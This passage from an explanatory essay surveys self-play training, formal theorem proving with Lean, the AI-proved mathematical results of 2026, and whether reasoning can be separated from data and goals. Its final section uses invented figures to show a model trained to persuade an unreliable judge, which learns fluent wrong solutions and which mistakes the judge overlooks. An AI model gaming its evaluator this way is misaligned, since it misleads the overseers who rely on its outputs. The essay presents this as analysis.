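In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out conditions under which self-play would not stall. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems can be linked only if every prover of the type being trained has a similar chance of proving each.

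The loop starts with theorems whose proofs are known. Training gives the prover a success rate of at least p on most of them, and the conjecturer then proposes theorems linked to them. The prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2, so its rate on a new theorem is usually at least p/2. It can therefore find proofs by trying repeatedly, and the new theorems join the training data for the next round.

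If the network is well connected, the number of theorems that the prover can prove after t rounds is at least a constant multiplied by

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

Here ε is the share of training theorems the prover fails to master, and the constant κ describes how well connected the network is. In the simplest case, at least 1/κ of the links from any finite group of theorems must lead outside the group. If κ is 2 and ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds.

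The guarantee fails if the theorems form a single chain, each linked only to its two neighbours. Only two links lead out of the known stretch, so the share of outward links shrinks towards zero as the stretch grows. The guarantee also requires ε to be small enough for the fraction in the brackets to exceed 1.

The number of theorems could grow exponentially without progress in mathematics, because a prover could learn to verify endless variations on the same sum. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. They propose a conjecturer designed to increase this number by spreading its statements more widely.

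The theory assumes an initial stock of proved theorems and a reliable way to find theorems of similar difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' experiments suggest that finding such theorems is not enough, because a trained conjecturer can find many statements of suitable difficulty without getting any closer to the theorems people want to prove.

### Bringing in outside documents

In SPICE, another 2025 system, the challenger reads a document from a large collection and writes a question and a reference answer based on it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. The challenger therefore has information that the solver may lack, and the reference answer comes from the document rather than from a vote among the solver's attempts.

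*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed collection with the open web. The system starts with the name of a subject and gradually divides that subject into narrower topics. It checks most new topics against the titles of Wikipedia articles, then searches for web pages about the narrowest topics. The challenger earns its highest reward for questions that the solver answers correctly half the time. The system tends to choose topics that have recently produced questions of suitable difficulty, but it keeps trying others in case the solver's weaknesses have changed.

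The researchers ran all three methods themselves and averaged the results over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Documents improved the results for all four models, but R-Zero achieved most of the gain without them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, R-Zero added 7.3 points and WIST, which uses documents, added 9.8. The advantage of documents may be larger in subjects that depend on facts about the world. When Li and colleagues directed WIST towards medicine, Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 14.8 points in medicine. This fits the view that computation cannot replace such facts. Using documents also means relying on human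 text, which self-play was supposed to make less necessary, although nobody has to turn the documents into questions by hand.

### Training without a verifier

Most requests to a language model, such as advice about a career or help with a story, have no answer that a program can check. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, train a proposer to write a request together with a hint. A second model, the generator, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's main reward measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its unassisted answer:

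δ = average of [log π(token | request) − log π(token | request, hint)]

The average runs over the tokens of the unassisted answer. A large δ means the hint makes the unassisted answer less likely. If the hint lowers the probability of a typical token from 0.60 to 0.57, δ is about 0.05, which is close to the average in the experiments. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repetitive requests.

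The generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. Huang and colleagues keep only pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because very large changes can make training unstable and may mean the hint revealed the answer.

After two rounds of G-Zero, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered the averages to 32.59 and 40.89. But four of the seven scores in each average come from the same instruction-following test, on which R-Zero reduced performance. R-Zero was still better at mathematics with Qwen, scoring 14.9% on the 2024 AIME compared with 11.2% for G-Zero.

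G-Zero's reward does not distinguish helpful hints from misleading ones, because both can make the original answer seem less likely. Its theoretical guarantee requires hints to improve answers in most cases. The small gains suggest that hints did so often enough to help for two rounds, but not that the method could keep improving a model indefinitely.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge, which scores answers, alongside the challenger and solver. The challenger learns to set tasks on which the solver gets low scores, and the solver learns to raise its scores. If the judge never improved, the solver would eventually learn all it could from the judge's scores.

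To train the judge without relying on its own scores, the researchers use pairs of answers in which one is probably better. They assume that the solver answers a task better than the challenger, which has trained only to write tasks. They also assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one the solver writes in a single attempt. Training minimises

−log σ(J(better answer) − J(worse answer))

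where J is the judge's score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the judge gives both answers the same score, the loss is about 0.69. If it scores the better answer 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13.

J-Zero beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods began to decline after two. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the judge. The assumptions behind the pairs could still fail, for example if the parts of an assembled answer contradict one another. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers, so the system began with an outside standard for good answers.

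## How much human mathematics the theorem-proving systems use

Formal mathematics is the best place outside games to test how much a machine can learn without people. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can be rewarded without a human judge. The check is equally strict for a system trained on thousands of human proofs and one that starts with only a few axioms. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and several in between.

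### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the one that most of this research uses, a complete theorem can take two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The letter h stands for a proof of "p and q". The second line is the proof, which takes the right half of h, then the left half, and pairs them.

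Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "integer". The kernel, a small part of Lean, determines that h.right has type q and h.left has type p, so the pair has type q ∧ p. This matches the first line, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the halves were in their original order, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

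People usually write long proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction" that construct the proof object automatically. The kernel checks the finished object, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what a mathematician intended. If a translator accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the result, although Lean will list the axioms a proof uses. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This can be quick. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a recent theorem about the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

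A formal proof also covers only what its statement includes. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof does not cover that result.

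### Starting from axioms

Minimo, introduced in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), uses the least human mathematics of these systems. It starts with the axioms of one subject at a time (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory) and a transformer with random parameters. The transformer has to invent statements as well as prove them, because axioms don't come with a list of theorems worth proving.

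A transformer with random weights would normally write nonsense, so at each step Minimo lets it choose only among tokens that could continue a well-formed statement. In arithmetic, for example, a place that needs a number can hold zero or the successor of another number, but not an equals sign. Fewer than 10% of attempts fail, and those that do reach the 150-token limit before completing a statement.

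This greatly reduces the problem of the first success. If a statement is ten tokens long and the rules allow three choices for each token, random choice produces that statement about once in 59,000 tries. Choosing randomly from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 10^47 tries.

Minimo finds proofs with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The proof environment lists the legal steps, so the transformer only has to rank them. Minimo measures the difficulty of a proven theorem by the probability that the transformer gave to the steps of its proof. If the steps of a three-step proof had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, whose logarithm is −4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the logarithm rises to −0.7, and the same theorem now counts as easy. The transformer also learns to write statements of a specified difficulty, and Minimo uses it to generate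 hard ones that the system can still prove.

Most searches fail, particularly at first, but they still produce useful data. A failed search for a proof that a × b = b × a might still prove that a + 0 = a. Minimo then relabels that part of the search as a successful proof of the simpler statement. Poesia and colleagues extracted hundreds of true statements and their proofs from failed searches this way.

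Minimo got better at proving theorems in all three subjects. It also improved on human-written theorems it had never trained on, from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players prove basic facts about whole numbers. This shows that a machine can begin learning to prove theorems without human proofs, problems or text. But the theorems are elementary, and people supplied the axioms, which mathematicians chose after centuries of work on those subjects.

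### Geometry from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, learned without human proofs or problems but relied on human rules of deduction. Trinh, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Many olympiad geometry problems require an added construction, such as a point or line the problem does not mention. A program can apply known rules to an existing diagram until no new conclusions follow, but there are infinitely many points it could add.

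The researchers created training problems that need such constructions by working backwards:

1. A program draws a random diagram by adding points one at a time. For example, it might draw a triangle ABC with AB = AC, then add D, the midpoint of BC.
2. A deduction engine applies rules of geometry and algebra to find everything that follows. Triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.
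3. The program picks one conclusion, here the equal angles, and traces back through the deductions to find which parts of the diagram the proof used.
4. It checks which of those parts the statement needs. The proof uses D, but the statement mentions only A, B and C. The program therefore removes D from the problem and makes "add the midpoint of BC" the first step of the solution.

The resulting problem is to prove that the angles are equal, and its solution begins by adding a point. The researchers produced about 100 million theorems with proofs from random diagrams, of which about 9 million needed an added construction. They trained a language model with 151 million parameters from scratch on all the proofs, then trained it further on those with added constructions.

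To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the deduction engine. If the engine can't find a proof, the language model suggests a construction, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. The researchers tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
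| Wu's method, the previous best, which converts geometry into algebra | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with human-designed rules for adding constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average IMO gold medallist | 25.9 |

The comparison between 18 and 25 is the most useful for assessing human data, because the same engine did better with constructions learned from synthetic problems than with those from human-designed rules. In one area of mathematics, a system came close to gold-medallist level without human demonstrations.

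The method depends on features of geometry that other subjects lack. A short list of rules covers most olympiad proofs, and the engine can apply them until nothing new follows. People wrote those rules and designed a language that could express only about three quarters of IMO geometry problems. Poesia and colleagues contrast this reliance on a specialised solver with Minimo, which can in principle start from the axioms of any subject.

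### Human problems, machine proofs

AlphaProof uses far more human mathematics. Its neural network of about 3 billion parameters learned from code, mathematical text and human proofs before it practised on the 80 million statements translated from human problems.

There are too few human-written formal proofs to train such a system on them alone. The largest collection that Poesia and colleagues knew of in 2024 combined libraries from five proof assistants and held about 500 megabytes of proofs, compared with terabytes of Python on GitHub. Google DeepMind therefore used a Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, often in many different ways for the same problem. In a test by Hubert and colleagues, a single translation attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. Even a wrong translation can provide practice, because it is usually still a statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove.

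Reinforcement learning then played a role similar to that of self-play in AlphaGo, which also began by imitating people. AlphaProof searches for proofs, Lean checks them, and the successful ones become training data. For the hardest problems, a language model writes large numbers of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof repeats this process on the variants and the original problem until it finds a proof of the original or runs out of time.

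Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the threshold for a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

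AlphaProof generated most of its training proofs itself, but nearly all its problems derived from human ones. People had judged the human problems worth solving and arranged many of them by difficulty in textbooks and competitions. AlphaProof therefore started with much of the curriculum that Minimo had to generate.

### The proofs of 2026

The systems that proved major new theorems in 2026 do not continue the move away from human data. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems for research mathematics typically give tools and a plan of work to general language models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. Some write in Lean and others in ordinary mathematical prose.

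In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge proposed it in 1991 to describe how waves focus. The conjecture is that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so it is much less focused at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The full result also implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

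OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes this and two other manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to advise on the release and to organise groups to understand the results, so their contribution came after the proof.

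On December 2, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. Adding √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, gives a system in which 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. Each such system has a class group, a finite set that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

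The proof concerns elements of the class group that give the identity when five copies are combined. The identity is always one of them, so the smallest possible number is 1, and the next is 5. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average number across all imaginary quadratic fields (the systems obtained by adding the square root of a negative number) would be exactly 2, as it would be if, for instance, a quarter of the fields had five such elements and the rest had one. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but nobody had proved it for 5.

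A second Google DeepMind paper shows that the class number (the size of the class group) is divisible by 3 for a positive proportion of both real and imaginary quadratic fields. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced both papers. The main theorems passed Lean's check without additional axioms, according to company documentation quoted in Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

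### What people contributed to them

Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and Concordia University, guided Cogentic and also used another agent, Aletheia 2. Google DeepMind says Cogentic produced both the initial discovery and the later advances under his guidance. Pagano had earlier been one of the mathematicians on Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Google DeepMind's paper about the original Aletheia.

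Cogentic has also worked without a mathematician. In November, Google posted six papers that the system had produced from the problem statements alone, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). One gives a faster method for factoring large integers, and the method's running time does not depend on unproved assumptions.

OpenAI has given its fullest account of human involvement for an earlier result. In September, its agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that staff chose the problem and told some groups of agents to try to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity,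 staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours. The human steps that OpenAI describes directed the search but supplied no mathematical arguments. The agents could consult a cached copy of the internet, so they had access to human mathematics while they worked as well as during training.

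The division of labour was slightly different for the August results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean.

The companies have disclosed much less about training. OpenAI says it began training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and updated the agents with a newer version during the search, but it does not describe the training data. Two mathematicians who used OpenAI's products had been working on a related fluid problem. OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models, but it considers this influence unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly.

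OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a release of hundreds of papers in October, gives estimates of computation, statistics on the problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues found that prompts were available only for those ten. This information isn't enough to determine how much a proof depends on pretraining, reinforcement learning or the documents an agent looked up.

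### Past a ceiling, but not without human data

The proofs of 2026 show that a model trained on human text can discover things people have not, which refutes a strict version of the claim that human data limits what a model can discover. They don't refute Silver and Sutton's milder doubt that imitation alone could take a machine past human ability, because these systems also searched, ran code and tested many approaches. Reasoning models typically go through reinforcement learning as well.

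Only a minority of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by luck in a wide search. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. Most of the others are general proofs.

But these results do not show that a machine could have found them without human mathematics. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician who examined the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, said that the literature contained "very similar ideas" that the model had not credited. A model trained on the literature could easily have borrowed those ideas, though the similarity does not prove that it did. The zeta function paper in the October release proves a new result but also builds openly on earlier work. Leech and colleagues note that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods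 compatible.

People also chose the problems. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, all of which had already attracted mathematicians' attention. Lean can't provide this valuable information about which questions are worth asking. A system that starts from axioms might keep proving true statements about waves without ever arriving at Sogge's conjecture.

AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and overtook its human-trained predecessors within weeks. In mathematics, however, the systems that start with human data are far ahead of Minimo, which starts from axioms alone. Minimo was a university project that used a tiny fraction of the computation behind AlphaProof, so it is unclear whether it was held back more by its lack of human mathematics or by its lack of computation. The obvious next experiment is to train a system from axioms alone on AlphaProof's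 scale, but no laboratory appears to have published such a run.

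## Whether reasoning can be separated from the data and goals that shaped it

A neural network has to learn its own procedure for reasoning, and what it learns may stay tied to the facts, examples and rewards it learned from. A pocket calculator, by contrast, follows a procedure that engineers designed. It stores no facts about the world, adds unusual numbers as reliably as common ones, and works equally well whatever the user's goal. Much of the debate over human data assumes that reasoning in general is like the calculator's arithmetic, so that a machine could acquire the same ability from textbooks, self-play or random programs.

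Reasoning could be separate from knowledge, from the training distribution (the mix of examples a system learned from) or from goals. Evidence for one kind of separation is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a model might reason well without most of its factual knowledge and still do worse on problems that rarely appear in its training text.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, believes reasoning can be separated from knowledge. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it develops internal procedures, such as the ability to learn from examples in its input. Karpathy thinks the knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on material unlike anything on the internet. He wants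 researchers to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes a description of this core as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

Such a model could look facts up when it needed them. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. When it reads a passage, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the knowledge in the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and says a model answers questions about a book much better when it is given the chapter to read.

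Karpathy still thinks the core has to come from pretraining on human text. At OpenAI he worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now says this was far too early, because an agent without a language model almost never earns a reward by chance. He thinks a model needs human text to become intelligent but could then do without most of the facts in it.

Sean Goedecke raises two objections in a blog post. A model that lost every example of a technique might also lose the ability to use it. Good reasoning may also need many parameters. Goedecke cites research by Anthropic in which a small model had a recognisable pattern of activity only for "dog", while a larger one also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If reasoning depends on broad concepts, a small core might not have room for them.

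### Cutting memorized text out of a model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested whether OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, uses the same parameters to recite and to reason. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change in a given direction.

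Suppose one direction matters a little for each of 1,000 passages, with a curvature of 1 on each. A second direction is used only to recite one memorized passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest. Averaged over all the passages, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second has only 0.1. The directions with the lowest average curvature are therefore good candidates for removal to stop recitation.

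For a matrix of weights W, the researchers computed two averages over ordinary text, A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]. Here a is the signal entering the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, the matrix splits into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Each component has a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The method doesn't require a list of texts to forget, although the researchers used memorized texts to choose the layers.

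| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation but left logical reasoning almost intact, which is good evidence that the two depend on partly different components. It also weakened the model generally, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

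The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, which doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and knowledge. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model worked out the numbers 20, 80 and 160 the same way as the original, but then gave their total as 220 instead of 260. The edit also damaged recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, but accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. The edit seems to have separated widely used components from narrowly used ones, and both facts and calculations can depend on the narrowly used ones.

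Merullo and colleagues do not know why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized sums or may calculate them using precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. They suggest their results could help developers train smaller models that specialize in reasoning.

The edited model kept roughly three quarters or more of its factual recall, so it was not yet a cognitive core. It had also learned to reason from the full training data before the researchers removed anything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use some of its logical skills without its memorized text, but not that it could have learned them without that text.

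### Answers that are probable as text

If a model follows a general procedure, its accuracy should depend on how hard a problem is, not on how common the answer is as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this with five language models and 11 tasks. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 reversed lists of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

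Task frequency also mattered. GPT-4 did well with a shift of 13 but poorly with a shift of 12, which is no more complicated but less than a hundredth as common in internet text. It could apply the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but struggled with a similar formula that has no special use.

McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to training on next-word prediction. They compare the effects to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar word is 50 times as likely in that position. If the model combines the two, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the decoding procedure never made mistakes, its evidence would outweigh any difference in frequency.

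The researchers mostly asked for answers without special prompting, and they claimed only that improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could plausibly remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

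OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy on a cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Differences between common and rare tasks also appeared on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

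No one appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. They may solve nearly all these short puzzles, in which case the length of their working would be a better measure than accuracy. Even if they still favour probable text, they are not confined to familiar answers, since they have proved new theorems.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal which procedure the model used. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning text barely affected performance. This shows only that some written steps were unnecessary, and the model could still have reached the answer by a general procedure that the text does not describe. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic over pattern imitation* reports that researchers at Arizona State University called models' written reasoning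 a "brittle mirage" because it fails on data unlike the training data.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from its own games, which were very different from human games. If it still developed the same concepts as human players, those concepts probably depend more on chess itself than on human examples.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts with probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a concept, such as the safety of the king, from the network's internal activity:

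g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is a list of the activations in one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe simple, so that it reads the concept from the network's activations instead of computing it. The researchers took concepts from the chess program Stockfish and added 116 of their own. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new positions.

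Many concepts were easy to predict from the trained network but not from the raw board or from a network with random parameters. They typically appeared about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. The network even represented whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. A second training run produced similar results.

AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones. Probes could hardly detect some human concepts, many of them involving pawns, and they became worse at predicting Stockfish's assessment of threats as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero's play also developed differently from how human chess developed historically. It began with different openings and tried a greater variety of moves.

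A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something that merely tends to occur alongside the concept. McGrath and colleagues explain in a 2021 preprint that changing the board cannot always show whether the network uses it. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen also puts the king in check. They could change the network's internal activity instead, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

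Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made this kind of internal change in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They found directions in the network that corresponded to known chess themes, then pushed its activity along them. This improved AlphaZero's moves on puzzles about those themes, and the most accurate directions helped most. The result is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the change affected what the network did.

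They then searched for concepts that people might not have. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, z⁺, with a worse line, z⁻. They looked for the simplest direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They kept a direction only if it captured information more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if examples of it could teach another network to play similar positions.

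Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the scores as percentages, which, with four puzzles per concept, correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
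| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's line moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. The advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work, so the detour only looks like a waste of time.

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have become better at guessing its style. The results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but are too limited to show how many such ideas exist.

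AlphaZero reached many human concepts without human examples, but it played by the same rules as people and with the same aim of winning. In Diplomacy, where several ways of cooperating can work, DORA developed conventions that did not suit human partners. Systems trained on different examples are more likely to learn the same concepts when the task favours one approach.

### Intelligence and final goals

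The best-known claim that reasoning is separate from goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Under the thesis, a machine could excel at all three even if its only final goal were to make paperclips.

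The orthogonality thesis has roots in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot by itself make them want anything. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. A philosopher who thinks that reason can discover moral truths, and that any rational being would act on them, would reject Hume's view. Bostrom thinks Hume's theory supports the thesis but isn't required for it, because a machine could be very good at planning even if its goals were irrational in a moral sense.

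The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training produces. In a trained system, the reward determines which inferences are worth learning. McCoy and colleagues similarly explain a language model's weaknesses by the task that shaped it. If a system is never rewarded for noticing a certain kind of mistake, it is unlikely to learn to notice it, however much training it gets. On this objection, developers cannot build a general reasoner first and then choose its goal, because the training reward has already shaped its reasoning.

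### One solver, two rewards

Suppose developers train two copies of a language model on the same mathematics problems. They reward the first copy for correct answers and the second for solutions that persuade a judge who cannot check every step. The invented figures below illustrate the effect of training each copy to reproduce only its rewarded solutions.

| Kind of solution | Share before training | Chance of persuading the judge | Share after rewarding correct answers | Share after rewarding persuasion |
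|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to follow | 20% | 90% | 40% | 26% |
| Correct but hard to follow | 30% | 40% | 60% | 17% |
| Wrong but fluent | 50% | 80% | 0% | 57% |

The first copy stops writing wrong answers, while the second writes more of them than before and loses many of its correct solutions because the judge could not follow them. To improve further, the first copy would have to get better at mathematics, but the second could instead learn which mistakes the judge overlooks and which phrases make it more likely to accept a solution.

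The example is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Persuading a judge takes prediction and planning, and the second copy could become extremely good at both. But the example also supports the objection, because the two copies would learn different inferences and so would differ in more than their goals.

How far the two copies diverge depends on the judge, because a model trained to persuade it learns sound mathematics only where the judge can recognise it. The judge here slightly prefers clear correct solutions to fluent wrong ones. If the developers repeated the same selection many times, the clear correct solutions would eventually replace the wrong ones, and the second copy would be correct as well as persuasive. If the judge slightly preferred the fluent wrong solutions, those would eventually replace the correct ones.

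The two copies would also share whatever they had learned in pretraining. If the developers began rewarding the persuader for correct answers, it might recover quickly because it could still do the mathematics. Two networks that started with random parameters would not have this shared knowledge. Pretraining may also explain why language models seem to fit the orthogonality thesis so well. The same model can argue for either side of a question when asked, and most of its abilities come from predicting text by people with many different aims.

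### What behaviour cannot show

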